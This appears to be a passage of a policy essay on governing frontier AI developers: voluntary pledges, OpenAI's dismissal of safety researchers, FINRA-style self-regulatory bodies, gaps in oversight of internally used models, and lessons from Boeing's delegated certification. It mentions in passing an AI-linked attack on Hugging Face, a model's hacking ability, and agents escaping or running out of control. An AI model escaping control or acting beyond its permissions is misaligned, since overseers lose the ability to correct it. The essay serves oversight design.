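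Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that many of the reviewers share its concerns. Four of the companies did not answer the survey. The letter grades are therefore a matter of judgement, but anyone can compare two versions of a company's policy to see whether it deleted a promise.

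### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

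The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems and, according to the researchers' letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. The researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

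Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and how OpenAI treated other employees who did something similar. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a reasonable rule about secrets and enforce it more strictly against people it finds troublesome.

OpenAI needs to be able to punish leaks, because a company that could not trust its staff with secrets would probably let evaluators see less. But employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may consult a lawyer before answering METR's next question, even if OpenAI was right to fire those colleagues. If their caution halved the chance of detection in the earlier example, from 20% to 10%, the penalty needed to deter the same breach would double to $2 billion. A written list of what staff may tell an evaluator, agreed before the evaluator arrives, would protect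 both the company and its employees.

### Promises that replace action

Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be doing something significant when it has changed nothing. The chemical industry's Responsible Care codes had a similar problem. A company may also get most of the benefit of a promise as soon as it makes it, through good publicity and easier recruitment, while most of the burden of keeping it comes later.

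But some commitments have changed what companies do. Anthropic says that its old policy led it to develop better filters to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, which it introduced in May 2025, and that the burden was reasonable. OpenAI gave up more in August 2026, when it put its largest planned training run on hold because of Astra's hacking ability.

Anthropic also faced serious consequences for its limits on military use earlier in 2026, when the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for this, and has more hope for stands a company takes now than for those it says it will take later. That seems right, because a company facing an immediate choice knows the consequences and has the public watching. Limits on internal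 research agents rarely get such attention. OpenAI's decision on Astra is better evidence about internal use, although it came only weeks after a major public failure.

### Private rules and public law

Companies may also adopt voluntary rules to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found a gap between what the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say about safety and the positions their companies take on legislation. A critic commenting on Karnofsky's post argues that safety advocates spent years on tests and conditional promises when they could have pressed governments to limit the computing power used for training. The reply was that almost no politicians wanted such limits. Neither side can show what would have happened if advocates had pressed for them.

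The laws that did pass count against the simplest version of this fear. California, New York and the EU now require large developers to have the kind of framework that companies first wrote voluntarily, and Williams and Freund describe those frameworks as a foundation for the new rules. Voluntary rules can give legislators a model to copy and evidence that compliance is possible.

Voluntary commitments can also limit what legislators ask for. California and New York copied from them the idea that each developer chooses its own safeguards and publishes a plan. The commitments did not prevent these laws, but they may have made them weaker than laws written from scratch. It is equally possible that stricter bills would have failed, since New York's legislature had to soften its bill before the governor would sign it.

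### Incumbents and antitrust

Established companies may favour rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Thomas considers this a minor risk at the frontier, where models already cost billions of dollars to train. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would add 0.5% to the costs of a developer that spends $1 billion, which is unlikely to keep anyone out, but 25% to those of a frontier-adjacent company that spends $20 million a year on AI. The California and New York laws avoid most of this problem by exempting smaller developers from their main duties, and Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing them unnecessary burdens.

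Rules can favour one business model over another even when compliance is cheap. The French developer Mistral, which came last in the index, told Axios that the grading penalises companies that publish their model weights and leave customers to add their own controls. Mistral has an obvious interest in this argument, but if only companies that keep their weights secret wrote a code, they could easily treat secrecy as a safety requirement. Mistral could still take several steps that do not depend on its business model, such as publishing a full safety framework.

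Antitrust law makes it harder for competitors to solve the problem in the table by agreement. If two developers signed a contract to keep the safeguard, each could count on getting 3. But US law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay new models could look like an agreement to restrict supply. A good motive may not make the promise legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

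Antitrust law allows other kinds of cooperation. Companies can generally develop common tests or warn one another about a security flaw, and the Frontier Model Forum already coordinates some of its members' work on risk. A company can also announce on its own what it will do if its rivals act responsibly, as Anthropic did, but regulators might look more closely if the rivals had privately agreed to make matching announcements. Cautious lawyers may advise against even lawful cooperation, so clearer guidance from antitrust regulators would help. Developers that want to promise one another to hold back a model would probably need more than guidance. Thomas notes that American brokers can set common standards without antitrust liability because Congress passed a law allowing it.

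## Self-regulation under state supervision

American brokers set their common standards through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), meaning that it is funded by its industry and makes and enforces rules for its members. In 2026 parts of the Trump administration, Google and the head of Google's AI laboratory all took up the idea of a similar body for frontier AI. Under such a body, a developer that kept a costly safeguard would know that its rivals had to keep it too. Most of the proposals are vague about the details that would determine whether the body covered AI that developers use internally.

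### How FINRA works

A firm must belong to FINRA to work as a broker, whereas a chemical company that disliked Responsible Care could leave its trade association and go on making chemicals. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and their fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget, which Thomas notes is almost as large as the SEC's.

FINRA writes its own rules and files them with the SEC. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. For example, a change to FINRA's fees, filed on 28 April, took effect when the SEC received it (SEC, 2026). For larger changes, the SEC invites public comments and then decides. FINRA proposed changes to its underwriting rules on 22 January 2026, and the SEC issued a release on them 91 days later. In difficult cases, the SEC legally has up to 240 days from publication to decide, about a fifth of the 39 months the AI Act took from proposal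 to entry into force.

FINRA's examiners inspect members' records and investigate suspected violations. If they find that a broker sold risky bonds to pensioners who had asked for safe ones, FINRA can order the firm to repay the customers, fine it, and suspend the broker or bar them for life. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The SEC can also sue the broker, even if FINRA has been lenient.

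The SEC had to strengthen these arrangements after a scandal. In the early 1990s Nasdaq dealers quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar. Two economists showed in 1994 that the dealers were avoiding the odd eighths, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, which ran Nasdaq, had policed the market poorly and that dealers had undue influence over the organisation. The SEC ordered it to give people from outside the industry a substantial role in its governance. FINRA's board now has 12 seats for public members, 10 for the industry and one for its chief executive.

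On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). FINRA argues that its predecessor's sale of Nasdaq in 2006 ended the conflict behind the original order, and that SEC oversight and an audit committee with a public majority would remain. The Nasdaq argument is reasonable, but the firms that FINRA examines would still gain a majority over the public members. Anyone modeling an AI self-regulator on FINRA should probably write the public majority into statute, so that the industry would have to persuade Congress to remove it.

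### A dozen members and secret findings

Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members. With so few, a dishonest firm would be easier to detect than among thousands, but the body would depend more on each firm. If twelve developers paid equal fees, each would provide 8.3% of the budget, whereas the average FINRA member provides about 0.03%.

Expulsion would also be a less believable threat. When FINRA expels a small broker, its customers move their accounts to another broker. If an AI body expelled a leading developer, millions of people and thousands of businesses would lose a service they rely on, and the body's governors would know that before they voted. Penalties on internal use may be easier to impose. For instance, the body could bar a developer's agents from editing training code for a month without interrupting service to customers.

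Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private organisation can exercise government power only if a public agency keeps control. In a commentary, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, points out that expulsion from FINRA can mean exclusion from the whole securities industry, and that an AI body able to block a model's release would have comparable power. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. In 2022, another appeals court objected that the agency supervising horse racing's private regulator could not change that regulator's rules, and Congress had to amend the law.

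The Cato Institute argues that tighter government control brings back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Agency review before an expulsion does take months, which is a minor problem in a dispute about record-keeping but a serious one if an AI agent is running out of control on the internet. A statute could avoid this by letting the public supervisor itself stop a dangerous model immediately, with a hearing afterwards.

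The need for secrecy has no good parallel in finance. A FINRA examiner who finds forged signatures can describe them in a public decision, but one who finds that an AI model can disable a power grid may have to keep the method from the board members who vote on the case, some of whom work for the developer's competitors. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy add that a body with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Nguyen used to be chief AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA).

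One proposal has three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings confidential to the developer, and classified details of what a model can do. These levels would be settled before the first secret finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set a limit. Even a bare rating would let the public see that a developer had failed a test, though they couldn't judge from it whether the test was any good.

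### How the designs differ

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the most detailed plan. It differs from Thomas's April version, which gave every member a seat on the board and had the developers pay the fees. By July, Thomas preferred elected industry governors, outnumbered by independent ones, and a levy on companies that sell computing power. The levy would make the body less dependent on any one developer, but it would not remove the conflict of interest, since Google both sells computing power and trains frontier models, and Amazon and Microsoft own large stakes in developers.

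Under Thomas's plan, Congress would require American developers of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations to join a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). The supervisor would be an enlarged version of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It would approve every rule and could order the SRO to write one by a deadline. Thomas expects that an SRO without such pressure would write only the minimum its statute required. Federal energy regulators can order the electricity grid's SRO to propose a standard on a particular problem, but they cannot impose consequences if the proposal is poor. Thomas's plan would let the supervisor write the rule itself.

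The plan would give the industry more influence than its share of board seats suggests, because an independent governor would need majority support from the industry governors as well as from the other independents. If there were ten industry governors, any five could block a candidate they considered too strict. Thomas sensibly wants independents whom the industry respects, but the supervisor could achieve nearly the same thing by consulting the industry without giving it a veto.

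Google proposed a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO) in June. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in a personal essay. Fortune (2026) reports that the leading developers would fund this body and that its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source AI community. The body would design tests, decide which models counted as frontier models and examine them. Under Google's plan, developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first, but would later become a condition of offering the model in the United States.

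Other designs rely on several private bodies instead of one. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the results they want and license competing private regulators. Each firm would have to buy supervision from one of them. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes participation optional. A developer that met the standards of a government-authorised private body would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. California's SB 813, a bill still pending in April 2026, would have a state commission license "independent verification organizations", which could grant legal benefits to companies that passed their checks.

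| Design | Who is bound | Who pays | Main powers | How rules change | Reach into internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, July 2026 | American frontier developers; foreign ones must comply but cannot vote | A levy on sellers of computing power | Audits, tests and extra conditions; the supervisor can suspend models and impose large fines | Small changes possible at once, larger ones in months, with the supervisor in control | Tests before internal use and audits of training |
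| Google and Hassabis | Volunteers at first, later every frontier developer in the US market | Leading developers | Tests before release | The body develops its own tests, but much of the procedure is unsettled | Little, if review is tied to release |
| Regulatory markets | Firms the government chooses to cover | Each firm pays its private regulator | The regulator's approval, needed for deployment | Private regulators adapt their methods to the government's goals | Depends on whether "deployment" includes internal use |
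| Private governance | Volunteers | Probably the certified developers | Certification, with a legal shield that can be lost | Each private body revises its own standards | Weak, because the shield concerns customers |
| SB 813 | Volunteers | Probably the verified companies | Verification, with legal benefits | A state commission sets standards for verifiers | Only as far as a volunteer's verification extends |

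Thomas argues that the alternatives turn into SROs once somebody works out the details. A government that licenses competing auditors, for example, has to check that their results are valid, and may end up repeating the tests itself. The criticism is fair, but repeating tests can be useful, as the pollution audits in Gujarat showed. The greater danger with competing bodies is that developers will choose the most lenient one, as banks could with credit-rating agencies.

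Under the private governance proposal, if one member's serious lapse leads the government to withdraw a body's authorisation, every member loses its legal shield, so each has a reason to avoid bodies with careless members. This recreates some of the common interest that nuclear utilities had after Three Mile Island. The incentive works poorly in a body with only one or two members, so Thomas thinks bodies would need a minimum size.

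### Models that never leave the company

A review before release comes too late for much internal use. If OpenAI had submitted GPT-4 for review a month before release, reviewers would first have seen it after about five months of possible internal use. If a developer only ever uses a model for its own research, the 30-day review period never begins.

This gap affects Google's plan most clearly. It also affects regulatory markets if "deployment" means release to a third party, as it does in California and New York law. Even Thomas's April article was mainly about testing models before dangerous abilities reached the public. The July version closes the gap. It requires models used only by a developer's own staff to pass safety tests too, and it lets examiners audit data selection and training.

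Private governance has a different weakness. It offers developers a legal shield against lawsuits over customers' misuse, which gives them no reason to submit a model that has no customers. The proposal would need another incentive for internal models, such as lower insurance premiums or protection from some penalties when a developer promptly reports an escape.

In finance, too, an examiner has had authority over the wrong part of a company. Bernard Madoff owned a brokerage that FINRA and its predecessor examined for years. His fraud, which collapsed in 2008, took place in his investment advisory business, which FINRA had no authority to examine. The SEC had that authority but missed the fraud despite several detailed warnings. Examiners would therefore need jurisdiction over internal models, but having it would not guarantee that they found anything.

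Nguyen and colleagues want developers to promise examiners both funding and access for several years, including access to internal systems they have not deployed. Tying the two together would prevent a developer from cutting off access after an unwelcome finding while still advertising its financial support. Thomas would make access a legal duty, which is stronger than a contract, but a contract could start sooner.

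None of the designs would do much to regulate the software company with early access to a frontier model. The developer would have to get the original model tested, but the software company would fall below the membership threshold and could then train the model further on its own code. Thomas would require companies that deploy openly available models to attest, under penalty, that they have not weakened the safeguards. Extending that duty to companies that adapt early-access models would be a small change and would cover one of the riskier ways a model can leave its developer without reaching the public. The retailer's hiring tool raises questions of fairness, not catastrophe, so employment law and the AI Act would still govern it.

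### Washington's plans in 2026

The federal government began with a voluntary scheme. President Trump had planned to sign an order on 21 May but withdrew it over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). On 2 June he signed a similar order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It invites developers to submit certain advanced models to federal agencies 30 days before release. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes classified benchmarks run by the NSA and calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, stresses that the order disclaims any authority to require a licence or advance clearance.

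The government soon showed that it could act forcefully without a licensing law. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 that month, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, and Thomas thinks neither side was satisfied with this approach. Developers find it harder to plan for an improvised ban than for a published rule, and the public can't learn from a private negotiation what the company had to fix.

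In July, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator modelled on FINRA (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan, under which the regulator would report to the SEC. The SEC has experience supervising self-regulatory organizations (SROs), but none in judging whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. The administration then circulated a draft executive order calling for an SRO for companies with state-of-the-art models. By August the order had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

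An order could have started such a body, but only Congress can make membership compulsory and give the rules the force of law. Thomas suggests that the president could meanwhile use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government special powers over industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and exempt it from antitrust law. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy from companies that ignored the resulting standards. That would deal with the antitrust problem quickly, but developers that didn't depend on federal contracts could still stay out.

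Anthropic had a different plan, set out in a confidential bill that it had been circulating in Congress. Politico published the bill on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic said that its own bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

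The bill and Thomas's plan differ most on who has to act first. Under Thomas's plan, a developer could not use a model until it had passed the tests, and a developer that disagreed with the result would have to appeal. Under Anthropic's bill, the developer could use the model unless the government won in court. The government would find it particularly hard to prove an imminent catastrophe if the model was internal, because most of the evidence would be on the developer's computers.

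By early December there was no public sign that President Trump had signed the SRO order or that Congress had created an SRO. Submitting a model under the June order was still voluntary, and the order did not require developers to submit models they never planned to release.

### Objections and replies

Critics of an AI SRO mostly accept that developers have knowledge the government needs, but doubt that a body paid for by developers will use that knowledge for the public. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published by the Brookings Institution in September, focuses on making developers' decisions serve the public interest. Wheeler regulated powerful companies as chair of the Federal Communications Commission. An SRO confined to catastrophic risk would leave much of the public interest to others. Thomas accepts this limit and does not expect the body to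 deal with job losses or copyright.

Nguyen and colleagues think the public would trust the body less if its remit were narrow, because it would then measure what companies and security agencies fear while ignoring people's worries about jobs, privacy and inequality. They would reserve seats for public-interest groups and allied governments, and protect funding for tests of effects on people's rights. This would give affected people more say than FINRA's public governors do. It could also slow the body down, since experts on biological weapons and experts on privacy would compete for the same budget and staff.

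In *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, an article for the Roosevelt Institute, former Treasury official Steele (2026) argues that SROs could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. Steele also warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Thomas replies that compliance costs are minor at the frontier and that the public supervisor would set the membership threshold. This answers the concern about fees better than the concern about influence, because a dozen established companies could still write tests that suited their own methods, even if newcomers could easily afford to take them.

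Supporters also doubt that a government agency could do the job as well. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging developers' safeguards. An SRO could pay engineers about $1 million a year, Thomas's benchmark for their salaries, which federal agencies cannot do. Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* adds that an SRO funded by member fees would not depend on annual votes in Congress and could update its tests quickly, while the government kept the final say. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a public agency the same freedom over pay, funding and procedure. But Congress has repeatedly given SROs this freedom and, according to Thomas, has never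 given it to a direct regulator.

Supporters such as Thomas also think a private SRO would be better protected from sudden changes of policy than an independent agency, because the president could not dismiss the SRO's board. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. The protection would be partial, because a politically controlled supervisor would still approve the SRO's rules and budget.

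Nobody here defends an SRO without a public supervisor, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Nguyen and colleagues would go furthest in dividing up the work. Industry money would have no influence on the definition of "safe". Developers would pay for shared testing tools, and independent institutions would run the tests. Their example pairs RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. This plan would avoid the worst conflict of interest, in which the same companies pay for the standard, the test and the tester. But the standards would need steady public or charitable funding, and few people can do the tests. A levy fixed by statute, which developers could neither withhold nor direct, would be a workable compromise.

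### Boeing's delegated safety checks

Public supervision can fail even when the supervisor has real legal powers. The FAA must certify an airliner's design before airlines can fly it, and it can refuse to do so. But it has never had enough engineers to examine every component, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

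The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could automatically push its nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful. The FAA officials who agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual did not know about that change. In both 737 MAX crashes, the sensor gave false readings and the software repeatedly forced the nose down.

Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this, and the investigators found no evidence that they had told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they had felt undue pressure. These employees were supposed to represent the public,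 but Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions.

Unlike the examiners at Boeing, an AI SRO's examiners would work for the SRO and not for the developer they examine. But parts of the proposals still resemble the Boeing arrangement. Thomas would have each developer appoint "safety officers" to approve its evaluations, and might require them to hold a licence from the SRO. An officer who refused to sign could then take the licence to another company. But there would be only about a dozen developers to work for, and an officer known for refusing might struggle to find another job.

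In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with their work. An AI statute could go further by requiring developers to get the SRO's consent before dismissing a safety officer. Under such a rule, if one of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had been a safety officer, the dispute would have gone to an outside body with access to the evidence.

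The FAA also lost track of a system that changed after officials first assessed it. This would happen far more often with AI agents, because an engineer can give an agent new permissions in minutes, whereas Boeing took years to develop the 737 MAX. A supervisor that relied on the developer to disclose each important change could lose track in much the same way. To avoid this, the supervisor would need to read the permission logs directly and repeat some of the tests itself, using staff who had never reported to the developer.
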